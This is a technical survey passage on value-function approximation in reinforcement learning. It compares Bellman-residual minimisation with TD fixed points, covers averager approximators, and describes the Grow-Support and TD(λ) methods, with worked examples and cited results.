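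Double sampling fixes this version, as it did the game, because the TD errors of +1/2 and −1/2 at A average to zero. According to Sutton and colleagues, this led many to believe that the mean squared Bellman error did not have the problem. They then split A into two states. Half the episodes start in A1, which always leads to B, and half in A2, which always leads to C. The two states have identical features, so the program has to give them the same value.

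Drawing a second sample is now useless, since a second step from A1 leads to B again. If B and C have their correct values and the two A states share the value 1/2, the Bellman residual is +1/2 at A1 and −1/2 at A2. The objective squares these residuals before averaging, so they no longer cancel, and the minimum again puts B at 3/4 and C at 1/4. Even exact descent on the Bellman residual therefore gives B and C the wrong values, which the features could represent exactly, to reduce an error at A that the features cannot remove. The TD fixed point only requires the TD errors to be uncorrelated with the features. Since A1 and A2 share a feature, their errors cancel, which leaves B at 1 and C at 0.

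Scherrer describes what happens in general when the process can enter a group of states but never leave it, and the features can represent the values inside the group exactly. If the weights used for the group affect no other state's estimate, the TD fixed point gives the correct value for every state in the group, whereas the residual minimum gives up accuracy there to reduce residuals outside it. He points out that this could seriously harm control, where a decision depends on the values of the states ahead.

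### Two processes with the same data

The versions with one A and with two look the same to a program that observes only features and rewards. But the residual minimum is at 1 and 0 with one A and at 3/4 and 1/4 with two, so the program cannot learn from any amount of data which answer minimises the Bellman error. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this into a general objection, which Zhang and colleagues list first among the arguments against the residual.

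Sutton and Barto compare two endless processes. In the simpler one, state A leads to B with no reward. From B, the process returns to A with a reward of 1 or stays in B with a reward of −1, each half the time. The other process has a third state, B′, with the same features as B. State A leads to B or B′ with equal probability and no reward. B always returns to A with a reward of 1, while B′ gives a reward of −1 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability. Both processes produce the same stream of data. Each A is followed by a run of states that look like B, and each state in the run earns −1 except the last, which earns 1. A run of any given length has the same probability in both processes.

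In the simpler process, all values and Bellman residuals are zero. In the process with the hidden state, the same zero estimates give a residual of +1 at B and −1 at B′. At γ = 0.95, the mean squared Bellman error is smallest when A is valued at about −0.33 and both B states at about 0.17. Lowering the value of A reduces the residual at B, even though A has its own weight and could have the value zero. The TD fixed point is zero in both processes. It depends only on the matrix A and the vector b, which are averages over observed features and rewards.

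The true value error, the difference between the estimates and the true values, also cannot be determined from the data, because processes with different value errors can produce the same data. But the weights that minimize it can still be found. On average, the squared difference between an estimate and the observed return exceeds the squared value error by a variance that does not depend on the weights, so the same weights minimize both. The weights that minimize the Bellman error cannot be found this way.

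This objection applies only when states share features and the program cannot tell them apart, which is common in large problems. A simulator that can restore the exact state avoids the problem, because the second sample then comes from either B or B′ rather than a mixture of the two. The program can then find the residual minimum, but in the split-A example that minimum is still at the values 3/4 and 1/4.

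### What a small residual guarantees

The argument for minimising the residual is that it limits the value error. In the maximum norm, the value error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the residual. Scherrer gives a version for the weighted mean squares that programs minimise in practice, with an extra factor of √C, where C is the largest ratio of a transition's probability to the weight of the state it leads to. In the two-state example C is 2, so the root mean square value error is at most about 28 times the root mean square residual. Scherrer's limit is loose, but it holds for any weighting that includes every state.

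The projected error provides no such limit. Scherrer uses Pythagoras's theorem to show that the squared residual is the sum of the squared projected error and the squared distance between TV and its projection. The TD fixed point makes the first term zero but does not constrain the second, which can be arbitrarily large.

Kolter's *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (2011) showed how bad the TD fixed point can be even when the features are almost perfect. His example has two states, and the next state is equally likely to be either one, whatever the current state. The discount factor is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. A single feature is 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so a weight of 1 gives values that are off by at most 0.001. Under the process's own distribution, half the data come from each state, and the TD fixed point has a weight of 0.998. If 71 per cent of the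 data come from the first state, the weight is about 3.7. At 71.2 per cent it is about −5.3, and it becomes infinite at a share between these two. The weight at the residual minimum stays at about 0.98 throughout this range.

The problem is again that A passes through zero, so an algorithm that reliably finds the TD fixed point would not help. Kolter concluded that convergence is not a sufficient criterion for a good off-policy method. His remedy keeps the fixed point but changes the weighting of the data. He looked for distributions under which one step of the process, followed by projection, never enlarges a function that the features can express. For these distributions, the value error at the TD fixed point is at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) times the error of the best fit, where κ is 1 for the process's own distribution and larger for others. A program can reweight its stored transitions until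 they meet the condition. A program that follows the policy it is evaluating does not need to reweight, because Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem already limits the error.

### Scherrer's comparison

Scherrer also found that both methods choose the weights at which the Bellman residual is uncorrelated with a set of test quantities, one for each weight. The TD fixed point uses the features φ(s), while the residual minimum uses φ(s) − γE[φ(s′)], the derivatives of the residual with the sign reversed. He describes both methods as oblique, or slanted, projections of the true value function onto the representable functions. The perpendicular projection gives the best fit, but finding its direction requires knowing where the process goes over its whole future.

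A slanted projection magnifies the part of the true value function that the features miss. Scherrer derived the largest possible magnification for each method from matrices with one row and column per feature. In the two-state example, these are the factors of 3.4 and 4.2 whatever the rewards, because with two states and one feature the missed part always lies along the same line. At γ = 5/6, the TD projection runs parallel to the representable functions, so it never meets them.

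To see which method does better in general, he generated random chains with 2 to 30 states and random rewards. From each state, the process moved to the next one or stayed put, with random probabilities. For every possible number of features, he combined 20 chains with 20 random sets of features and state weights, and repeated this for four discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. He computed both answers exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the comparison.

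The TD fixed point was closer to the true values in more than half of the problems, whatever the number of states and features. But when it was worse, it was worse by a larger margin, and the average ratio of its error to that of the residual minimum was above 1. Averaging ratios favors the method in the denominator. If TD had half the residual minimum's error in one problem and twice its error in another, the average would be 1.25. However, Scherrer also compared each method with the best fit. In that comparison, the average error of the TD fixed point had spikes while that of the residual minimum varied smoothly, and he called TD the riskier method.

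Scherrer's worst-case formula seldom predicted which method would do better unless there were almost as many features as states. He also expected sampling to favour TD, because minimizing the residual usually requires double sampling and he believed its estimates to be noisier. The random state weights probably favoured the residual, since they made every test off-policy, where the TD fixed point has no guarantee.

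### The dispute moves to neural networks

Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, asked whether a small residual leads to a good policy. They adjusted the policy directly and compared maximising its average value with minimising the residual of its value function under the operator T that takes the best action. For the residual, they proved a bound on how far the policy falls short of the optimal one. The bound contains a mismatch factor, the largest ratio of the discounted share of time the optimal policy spends in a state to that state's share of the samples.

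Geist and colleagues tested both objectives on randomly generated decision processes, using exact gradients so that neither double sampling nor noise could affect the results. Minimising the residual worked well only when the samples closely matched the states that the optimal policy visits, which a program cannot know in advance. Maximising the average value worked with any sampling distribution. This difference was not expected from the theory, because the known guarantees for both objectives contain the same mismatch factor. The experiments used the exact value function of each policy, whereas Baird's method adjusts an approximate one, so they did not test his method itself.

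Zhang and colleagues, whose mixed updates improved learning in simulated control, also applied them to predictions from a learned model. Their program learned a deterministic model of the environment and used it to predict the results of slightly altered actions. The value network had not trained on the predicted next states, so its estimates there could be poor, but a semi-gradient update would still use them as targets. The residual update also corrects the estimate at the next state. In most of their tests, this approach improved learning more than an established method that runs the model several steps ahead.

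In one test of policy evaluation, changing the estimate at the next state made the results worse. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, trained neural networks to evaluate a fixed expert policy in five simulated robot tasks. The tasks and the policy were deterministic, so double sampling was unnecessary, and the networks were flexible enough to reach a low Bellman error, so the restrictions of linear features did not matter either. They compared minimising the residual directly with fitted Q evaluation, which computes its targets from a frozen copy of the network.

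On data from noisy versions of the expert, fitted Q evaluation had the smaller value error in all 25 combinations of task and noise level. Its average error ranged from 3 to 40 per cent of the average true value, against 36 to 81 per cent for residual minimisation. Yet residual minimisation always had the lower mean squared Bellman error, at most 5.4, against at least 17 for fitted Q evaluation.

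Missing data explain part of this. Suppose all rewards are zero and the data contain a transition from one state to another, but none from the second state onwards. Giving the first state the value 100 and the second 100/γ makes the Bellman error on the data zero, although both values should be zero. A method that can adjust the next state's value can therefore reach zero error with the wrong values. Fitted Q evaluation keeps its targets fixed during each fit, so it depends on the network to generalise sensibly to the missing states.

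Errors can also cancel when no data are missing. If every estimate is too high by 1 and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.01 in size, because the value of the next state is too high as well. If the estimates are off by 1 at random in either direction, it averages 1. Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect on a single run of 1,000 steps by a simulated running robot, with every relevant transition in the data. They added a network trained directly on the observed returns:

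| Training method | Average Bellman error | Average value error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Observed returns | 2.76 | 2.75 |

These results do not contradict the guarantee. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows an average value error of up to 100 times the average Bellman error, and it applies only if the average covers all the states that the policy goes on to visit. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that the residual can be used as a training objective on the policy's own data, where lower Bellman errors went with lower value errors within a single method. They object to using it to compare methods, or to train on off-policy data that leave out relevant states.

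### Where the question stands

Neither answer is better in every problem. Much of the recent work looks for settings in which the known objections to the residual are weaker. In *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, Lee and Yang (2026) return to linear features and study the residual when T takes the best action. The action that looks best changes with the weights, so the squared residual is piecewise quadratic, with kinks where the pieces meet. They proved that a suitable form of gradient descent still leads to stationary points, and that under a regularity condition these points solve an equation with an oblique projection like Scherrer's. Repeated projection has no such guarantee in control, and its fixed point may not exist. But the residual can have several stationary points of different quality, and Lee and Yang concede that minimising it is often less efficient in practice and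 harder to extend to learning from samples.

Residual methods have also been applied to language models. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) uses a method from Yuan and colleagues that measures the Bellman error over a whole generated answer instead of each step. The method needs one answer per prompt and no separate value network, and the paper claims that it avoids double sampling. Text generation suits residual methods anyway, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so the transition is deterministic once the token is chosen.

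When transitions are random, theorists have to assume more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from stored data, relies on Bellman completeness, which means that applying T to any function the approximator can represent gives a function it can also represent. The two-state example violates this condition, because T gives both states the same value, while the feature makes one state's value twice the other's. When the condition holds, a program can estimate the Bellman error with guaranteed accuracy. But projection then leaves TV unchanged, so the Bellman error equals the projected error, and the residual minimum and the TD fixed point are the same.

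## Approximators that cannot amplify errors

Whereas Baird changed what the program minimises, another remedy from 1995 keeps fitted value iteration and restricts the approximator. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved that the iteration converges for a class of approximators he called averagers, which includes k-nearest-neighbour. An averager predicts the value of a state by averaging the targets it receives for other states, so a prediction always lies within the range of those targets. Convergence does not depend on how often each state appears in the data, so off-policy data cannot make the estimates diverge. However, the program can no longer extrapolate, and it needs far more data as the number of state variables grows.

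### Why averaging is safe

In each round, the program applies T to its current estimate to compute a target yⱼ for each of n sampled states. It then fits the approximator to these targets. An averager predicts the value of any state s as

V(s) = β₀(s)c(s) + β₁(s)y₁ + … + βₙ(s)yₙ

where c(s) is a constant chosen in advance and the weights β are non-negative and add up to 1. The weights may depend on s and on the positions of the sampled states, but not on the targets, so they stay the same from round to round.

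Suppose two sets of targets, y and z, differ by at most m at any sampled state. The constant term is the same for both, so the two predictions for s differ by the sum of βⱼ(s)(yⱼ − zⱼ) over the sampled states. Each term is at most βⱼ(s)m in size, and the weights sum to at most 1, so the predictions also differ by at most m. The fit is therefore a non-expansion in the maximum norm.

T is a contraction in the same norm, so a full round of T followed by the fit also multiplies distances by at most γ. The iteration therefore has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting values.

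When the training samples come from the states the policy itself visits, neither the Bellman operator T nor the fit amplifies the root mean square error. An averager gives the same guarantee for the maximum norm, and there the argument also holds when T takes the best action, a case that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem left open.

The simplest averager for the two-state example gives both states one shared value v. Both targets are then 0.95v, as is their average, so each round multiplies v by 0.95 and it shrinks instead of growing. However, a single shared value cannot represent state values in the ratio 1 to 2, which the original feature could.

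### How a straight line amplifies errors

A straight line through two targets, y(0) at x = 0 and y(1) at x = 1, has the value 2y(1) − y(0) at x = 2. If y(1) rises by 1 and y(0) stays fixed, the prediction at x = 2 rises by 2. The weights 2 and −1 add up to 1, as an averager's do, but because one weight is negative, the other can exceed 1.

Extrapolating with a fitted line can cause divergence when the predictions feed back into the targets. Suppose all rewards are zero, the episode ends at x = 0, and the state at x = 1 leads to a state at x = 2 that is not in the sample. A line through the values at x = 0 and x = 1 predicts 2y(1) at x = 2. With γ = 0.95, each round therefore multiplies y(1) by 1.9, and an initial error of 1 exceeds 600 after ten rounds. A nearest-neighbour approximator would use y(1) as the value at x = 2, so each round would multiply the error by 0.95.

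A least-squares line can amplify errors even at its own training points. The line fitted to targets at 0, 1 and 2 predicts ⅚y(0) + ⅓y(1) − ⅙y(2) at the first point, so targets of 1, 1 and −1 produce a prediction of 4/3. In the two-state example, the weights are all positive but too large. The fit predicts 0.4y₁ + 0.8y₂ for state 2, and these weights sum to 1.2, so two equal targets came out a fifth too high.

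The same test sorts the common methods:

| Method | How it predicts the value of a state | Averager? |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest-neighbour | Mean of the targets at the k closest sampled states | Yes |
| Grid interpolation | Weighted average of the targets at the surrounding grid points | Yes |
| State aggregation | One shared value for each group of states, an average of the group's targets | Yes |
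| Kernel averaging | Average of the targets, with weights that fall with distance | Yes |
| Linear or polynomial regression | Sum of the targets, with weights that can be negative or add up to more than 1 | No |
| Local weighted regression | Line or plane fitted mainly to nearby targets | No |
| Neural network | Nonlinear formula with no fixed weights on the targets | No |

Regression trees average the targets within each leaf, so a tree or an ensemble of trees is an averager as long as the splits do not change with the targets.

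In Boyan and Moore's experiments, all four divergent cases involved methods from the last three rows. These methods also converged in several cases, so being an averager is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. A fit that enlarges the largest difference by a factor κ still gives a contraction if κγ is below 1. In the two-state example κ is 1.2, so the iteration converges for γ below 5/6, and divergence begins exactly at that threshold.

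### An exact solution to a different problem

Gordon also showed that fitted value iteration with an averager is exact value iteration on a different decision process. When an action leads to s′, the program uses the average of the yⱼ with weights βⱼ(s′). This average equals the expected value if the process jumped from s′ to sampled state j with probability βⱼ(s′), and otherwise ended with value c(s′). The new process has only the n sampled states, and ordinary value iteration on it produces the same numbers, round by round, as fitted value iteration on the original.

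For example, suppose a vehicle moves along a line from 0 to a goal at 2 in steps of 0.25, with a reward of −1 for each step. The sampled states are 0, 1 and 2, and the program interpolates linearly between them. A step from 0 leads to 0.25, where the predicted value is ¾V(0) + ¼V(1). In the derived process, the vehicle therefore stays at 0 with probability ¾ and jumps to 1 with probability ¼. From 1, it jumps to the goal with probability ¼.

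The real vehicle needs exactly eight steps. The derived one averages four steps per jump, so it also averages eight in total, but the number varies. With γ = 0.95, the true value of the start is −6.73, but fitted value iteration converges to −6.35 because, under discounting, a delay of random length lowers the value less than a fixed delay with the same mean.

With several actions, the designer applies the same construction to each. The program can compute in advance where every action leads from every sampled state, then pass the resulting table to any exact solver. On a graphics processor, value iteration can handle tables with millions of states. The equivalence also limits the estimates to returns that are possible in the derived process. In the vehicle example, estimates that start between −20 and 0 stay in that range.

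The derived process may still approximate the original poorly. With nearest-neighbour prediction instead of interpolation, the value at 0.25 is V(0), so the derived vehicle never leaves the start. The estimate converges to −20, as guaranteed, although the true value is −6.73. Finer sampling would fix this, but the convergence proof does not show that it is needed.

Without discounting, the same approximator would not converge, because each round would lower the estimate by another 1. *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* extended Gordon's results to undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. T is then a contraction in a maximum norm that weights states differently. The fit must also be a non-expansion in this norm, and nearest-neighbour prediction in the vehicle example is not.

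### How far the answer can be from the truth

Let M stand for the fit, V* for the true value function and V̂ for the fixed point of the iteration, so that V̂ = MTV̂ and V* = TV*. Double bars denote the maximum norm. By the triangle inequality,

‖V̂ − V*‖ ≤ ‖MTV̂ − MTV*‖ + ‖MV* − V*‖

The first term on the right is at most γ‖V̂ − V*‖, because a round is a contraction. Moving it to the left gives

‖V̂ − V*‖ ≤ ‖MV* − V*‖/(1 − γ)

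The numerator is the error the averager would make if its targets were the true values. This agrees with Gordon's statement that fitted Q-learning has bounded error if fitting the true Q-function gives a result near the original.

Another form of the bound uses the distance ε from V* to U, the closest function that the averager reproduces exactly (MU = U). Since the fit does not enlarge distances, V* and MV* are both within ε of U. The numerator, which is the distance between V* and MV*, is therefore at most 2ε, and the error of the fixed point is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

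This second form can be much looser than the first. Suppose the true values at eleven points are 0, 1, 2, …, 10, and the averager replaces each one with the mean of the values at that point and its two nearest neighbours. It leaves the nine interior values unchanged and moves the two end values by 1, so the first bound is 1/(1 − γ). But this averager reproduces only constant functions exactly, and the best constant, 5, is off by 5 at the ends, so the second bound is 10/(1 − γ).

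For state aggregation, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the error is at most the largest difference in true value between two states in the same group, divided by 1 − γ. The best shared value for a group is midway between its highest and lowest true values, so ε is half of this largest difference, and the bound is again 2ε/(1 − γ). They also showed that the error can be this large.

The two-state example can reach the limit if the step from state 1 to state 2 earns a reward of 1. The true values are 1 and 0, so the best shared value is ½ and ε = ½. If the program computes targets only in state 1, the shared value v satisfies v = 1 + 0.95v, so v = 20. The error in state 2 is then 20, which equals 2ε/(1 − γ). The program counts the reward again in every round because it treats state 2 as if it were state 1.

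For Tetris, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used a discount factor of 0.9999, at which the bound allows an error of 10,000 times the largest difference within a group. They called this wide margin distressing but expected few practical problems to come close to it. They regarded the bound as a minimum requirement for a sound method.

### Which states should count

A group's shared value depends on how much weight each state receives. If state 2 receives a share p of the updates in the last example, the shared value is 20(1 − p). The iteration converges for every p, but to values ranging from 20 down to 0. Equal weights give 10, which is far above both true values. The process's own distribution, in which state 2 eventually receives all the weight, gives 0.

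Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved convergence for a method that incrementally learns one value for each group of states. Each update draws a random state from a group, computes its target and moves the group's value part of the way towards it. The values converge with probability one if the drawing probabilities stay fixed within each group, the program keeps updating every group, and the step sizes shrink on the usual schedule. The theorem assumes known transition probabilities, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that it extends easily to TD(0) and Q-learning. Q-learning with aggregated states can therefore bootstrap from off-policy data without diverging.

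They recommended spreading the samples over many states in each group, since a few states may not represent the rest, but they had no theory for choosing the sampling probabilities. Van Roy later supplied part of one by proving bounds on the performance lost when a policy is derived from aggregated values. The bounds are better when each state is weighted by the share of time the resulting policy spends in it. This weighting leads to the same fixed points as TD(0).

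These shares, however, depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the values. Gordon showed how this can cause problems for sarsa, an on-line relative of TD(0) that learns Q-values for the policy it is currently following. In his example, the program chooses between an upper and a lower path to a goal. The last step costs 1 on average on the upper path and 2 on the lower path, but the approximator gives both last steps the same Q-value. The two initial actions therefore have the same expected target, and random variation in the costs determines which one looks better at any time.

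Gordon let the program take the apparently worse action 10 per cent of the time. The updates pull the shared value towards 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 while the upper path looks better, and towards 1.9 while the lower path does. Each path looks better infinitely often, so the value oscillates forever. Gordon plotted the first 2,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and pointed out that gradually reducing the learning rate to zero would not have helped.

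Gordon proved that the oscillation is bounded for linear fits such as state aggregation, in which fitting a second time changes nothing. The estimates approach a region around the true Q-function with radius 2‖c‖/(1 − γ′), where c is the part of the true function that the approximator cannot represent and γ′ is the contraction factor of the average update. If the program seldom visits some state-action pair, γ′ is close to 1 and the region can be large. If c is zero, sarsa converges to the true Q-function even while the policy changes. It also converges, though not necessarily to the true function, if the program follows a fixed exploration policy.

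### What an averager can represent

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two Tetris features are the wall's height, from 0 to 20, and its number of holes, from 0 to 200, so a table over them has only 21 × 201 = 4,221 entries. All walls with the same height and number of holes share a value, however different they look.

In principle, such a table can be accurate. If a designer grouped states by their optimal values, in bands of width 0.1, the table could represent every value to within 0.1. But the optimal values are what the program is meant to compute. Adding features doesn't easily solve the problem, because the number of table entries grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with twenty values each would require about 10¹³ entries.

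Grouping states makes the estimated values jump at group boundaries. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proposed soft state aggregation, in which a state can belong partly to several groups and its value is a weighted average of theirs. They proved convergence for any fixed set of memberships. The estimates are smoother with the same number of stored values, though each still lies between the lowest and highest group values.

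Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved convergence for a class of linear approximators that includes interpolation and localised basis functions, features that each respond mainly to one region of the state space. Such results show that the same features can be safe or unsafe for fitted value iteration, depending on how the program fits them.

In the two-state example, the program can keep the original feature but fit the weight only to y₂, the target for state 2. State 2 then gets the value y₂, and state 1 gets ½y₂, which is an average of y₂ and the constant zero. The fit is therefore an averager, and the weight is multiplied by 0.95 each round. If the program instead fits the weight only to y₁, the target for state 1, the value of state 2 becomes 2y₁ and the weight is multiplied by 1.9 each round.

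With a reward of 1 for the step from state 1 to state 2, the fit to state 2 gives a weight of zero. Its root-mean-square error is 1.12 times that of the best possible fit, compared with 3.4 times at the residual minimum and 4.2 times at the TD fixed point. The 1.12 ratio is the same for any rewards. But the method ignores what happens in state 1, and a designer with thousands of states would have to find a few whose features are extreme enough to keep all the other predictions within range.

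Non-expansions form a wider class than averagers. The convergence proof requires only that the absolute values of the weights in each prediction sum to at most 1. For example, if a single feature is 1 in one state and −1 in another, with targets y₁ and y₂, least squares predicts ½y₁ − ½y₂ for the first state. The negative weight means this fit is not an averager, but it still cannot enlarge the largest error.

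A designer can also constrain a regression to meet this condition. The least-squares line through three equally spaced points violated it, with a factor of 4/3 at the ends. Keeping the line's height at the middle point but reducing its slope by a third makes the prediction at the first point ⅔y(0) + ⅓y(1), which is safe. However, the constrained line is too flat whenever the true values lie on a sloping line, which the unconstrained fit would have reproduced exactly. It is also safe only at the three points, so the designer would need further constraints for any other states that the targets use.

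### Learning from stored transitions

So far the program has known the transition probabilities or drawn its samples from a model. Kernel-based reinforcement learning applies averaging directly to stored transitions. To estimate Q(s,a), the program looks at past occasions i on which it took action a in some state sᵢ, received a reward rᵢ and moved to s′ᵢ. It then computes

Q(s,a) = Σ kᵢ(s)[rᵢ + γ max Q(s′ᵢ,a′)]

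where the maximum is over the next action a′. The weights kᵢ(s) are non-negative, add up to 1 and decrease with the distance between s and sᵢ. A round is a contraction for the same reason as before.

The method needs only one next state for each stored transition, because it approximates the expectation in T by averaging over the next states of neighbouring transitions. In *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Average-Cost Problems*, Ormoneit and Glynn (2002) developed an algorithm based on local averaging for minimising the long-run cost per step, without discounting. They presented it as a class of methods that, unlike temporal-difference learning with linear features or neural networks, always produces stable estimates.

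The accuracy of the stable estimates depends on the width of the kernel, the distance over which it averages. A wide kernel mixes states with different values, while a narrow one leaves few transitions in each average, so chance has a larger effect. Taking the maximum over actions then favours averages that are too high by chance. For the estimates to approach the true values as data accumulate, the kernel must narrow, but slowly enough that the number of transitions in each average keeps growing. The true values must also vary smoothly, since otherwise even nearby states can have very different values.

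Jain and Sharma later followed the same approach in an algorithm for continuous states. The algorithm uses nearest neighbours and treats each round as applying a random operator. They allow other fitting methods only if these are non-expansive and become uniformly accurate as the data grow.

Averaging is least suited to problems where the data miss part of the state space. In Boyan and Moore's gridworld, the optimal cost is 20 − 10x − 10y, which is zero at the goal corner. In the half of the square farther from the goal, the costs all lie between 10 and 20. If the training data were exact costs sampled only from that half, an averager without added constants would predict a cost of at least 10 at the goal. Linear regression would continue the slope and correctly predict zero. However, its ability to predict values outside the range of its targets also allows it to amplify errors.

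Filling the gaps with data becomes impractical as the number of state variables increases. Suppose each variable ranges from 0 to 1, the samples are spread evenly, and a good average needs ten samples within 0.1 of the current state in every variable. This takes about 50 samples with one variable, 250 with two, about 156,000 with six, and almost 100 million with ten. In his doctoral thesis, *Approximate Solutions to Markov Decision Processes* (1999), Gordon looked for a middle ground between representations too limited to scale to large problems and representations too complicated to analyse.

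## Replacing bootstrapped targets with simulated returns

An averager's predictions never leave the range of its targets, which keeps it stable but prevents it from extending a trend beyond the data. Boyan and Moore wanted to keep approximators that can extrapolate, such as polynomials and neural networks. Their algorithm, Grow-Support, therefore uses the costs of simulated runs to the goal as training targets, never its own estimates. These targets are exact when actions have deterministic outcomes but noisy when outcomes are random, which can slow learning.

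### How Grow-Support works

The task is to reach a known goal region at the lowest total cost. The program first draws a finite sample of states. It maintains a subset of them, the support, whose costs it treats as settled. Initially, the support contains only the sample states inside the goal region, each with a cost of zero. In each round, the program fits the approximator to the support alone and then tests every sample state outside it.

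The program tests a state by trying each action and running a rollout from the resulting state. A rollout is a simulated run that follows the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated remaining cost. It succeeds if it reaches the goal at a cost that exceeds the approximator's prediction for the rollout's starting state by no more than a small tolerance ε. If any rollout succeeds, the tested state joins the support with the lowest total cost found, including the cost of the first action. The program never revises this cost. It stops when a round adds no state or when the support contains the whole sample, so it always terminates.

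For example, take the vehicle that moves towards a goal at 2 in steps of 0.25, with each step costing 1. The sample consists of the nine points from 0 to 2, the approximator is a straight line, and ε is 0.5. In the first round, the support contains only the goal, so the fit is zero everywhere. The state at 1.75 passes because one step takes it to the goal. Every other state fails because it needs at least one more step after the first, which would exceed the budget of 0.5. In the second round, the line through the two settled costs is 4(2 − x), which is correct everywhere, so the other seven states all pass. Exact value iteration would need eight rounds to find the correct cost for the state at 0.

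### Why a fitting error cannot feed on itself

Suppose the second-round fit had wrongly predicted a cost of 5 at 0.25, where the true cost is 7. Value iteration would train on a target of 6 for the state at 0, and the next round's targets would build on the error. In Grow-Support, no path from 0.25 can reach the goal within the budget of 5.5, so the state at 0 would stay out of the support. If the fit had predicted 9 instead, the rollout would still have cost 7, provided the greedy policy headed for the goal, and the state at 0 would have entered the support with its correct cost of 8.

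The estimates determine which actions a rollout takes and the maximum cost it may accumulate, but the recorded cost is always that of an actual path. A bad estimate can keep a state out of the support set or lead a rollout along a suboptimal path. Recorded costs can therefore be too high, but never too low. Underestimates had made the quadratic fit diverge in the gridworld, and the rollout test rejects any underestimate larger than ε.

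Boyan and Moore ran the algorithm on the combinations of task and approximator that had diverged under smooth value iteration. With quadratic regression on the gridworld, the support grew from 4 states to 12 and then to all 256. With local weighted regression on the puddle task, the support included all but three states within five rounds, and the resulting policy was optimal.

The car-on-a-hill problem was harder. A car below a certain speed cannot climb straight to the goal and must first reverse up the opposite slope, so the optimal cost jumps at that speed. With a neural network, Grow-Support stopped after 14 rounds with 206 states in the support. It left out 50 states near the jump, probably because a smooth network underestimates the cost on the high-cost side. The policy was optimal within the support, and the program could identify the states it had failed to learn, which value iteration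 cannot do when it diverges.

The algorithm reached a near-optimal policy in all eight combinations from the earlier comparison. It took no more computation than value iteration, and often much less, because it needed few rounds and did no further work on settled states.

### Where Grow-Support applies

The program needs a simulator that can start from any sampled state, a goal to begin from, and an approximator that can represent the final costs. The approximator does not have to fit the intermediate functions of value iteration, which caused the trouble in the gridworld, but it must extrapolate slightly beyond the support, because a state can join only if the estimates already guide a rollout from one of its neighbours to the goal. Wang and Dietterich (2001) pointed out in *Stabilizing Value Function Approximation with the BFBP Algorithm* that most regression methods are least reliable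 at the edge of their training data, so the support can stop growing too early.

The published algorithm also assumes that actions are deterministic. If outcomes are random, a single rollout may succeed by luck, so the program has to average many rollouts for each state. Boyan and Moore (1996), in *Learning Evaluation Functions for Large Acyclic Domains*, introduced a related algorithm, ROUT, for large stochastic tasks in which no state can recur. ROUT looks for a state whose estimate disagrees with its one-step target, even though the estimates for later states on simulated runs from it all agree with their own targets. It then trains on that state's one-step target, so it bootstraps only from estimates that have passed this check.

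### λ as a dial between bootstrapping and full returns

TD(λ), the family of algorithms to which TD(0) belongs, offers a gradual choice. A program can observe n rewards before it bootstraps, which gives the target

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

TD(λ) averages these targets over all n, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. At λ = 0 only the one-step target counts, and at λ = 1 the target is the full return, with no estimate in it. At λ = 0.9, the program looks ten steps ahead on average. It does not have to wait for those steps. It keeps a decaying record of recent features, the eligibility trace z, and uses each new TD error to correct earlier estimates as well:

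z ← γλz + φ(s),  θ ← θ + αδz

A target that bootstraps after n steps multiplies differences between value functions by at most γⁿ. The average over all n therefore contracts by the factor γ(1 − λ)/(1 − λγ), which falls from γ to zero as λ rises. If the program follows the policy it evaluates, projection does not enlarge distances, and the argument that bounded the error of averagers applies again. With linear features, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the error at the point of convergence is at most

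(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

times the error of the best fit. For γ = 0.95, the table gives this limit and two other quantities:

| λ | Limit on error relative to best fit | Growth of the weight per refit in the two-state example | Variance of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10.3 |

The third column shows that longer returns can restore stability even where the limit does not apply. In the two-state example, if the program starts simulations equally often from both states, lets each run continue, and refits the weight by least squares, the weight shrinks for every λ above about 0.74. A stable fit can still be inaccurate. With rewards added, the fixed point has 4.2 times the error of the best fit at λ = 0 and 2.1 times at λ = 0.9, but its error becomes arbitrarily large near λ = 0.74. The remedy also requires simulations that follow the evaluated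 policy after the start, because stored runs of another policy would give that policy's returns.

The last column shows how variance increases with longer returns, assuming that every reward has independent noise with a variance of 1 and that the estimates add none. A full return then has about ten times the variance of a one-step target, so a program needs about ten times as many samples to average the noise down to the same level. In real tasks, the ratio depends on how much the estimates vary between next states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy read their bound as strong evidence that higher λ gives more accurate results in the limit, but they noted many reports of faster learning with λ below 1 and left the effect of λ on learning speed as an open problem.

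### Sutton's reply

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning: Successful Examples Using Sparse Coarse Coding*, published a year after the divergence experiments, Sutton (1996) reported good results on all three control tasks. He used sarsa(λ), the version of sarsa with TD(λ) targets. His program learned on-line from complete trials, without a model of the task.

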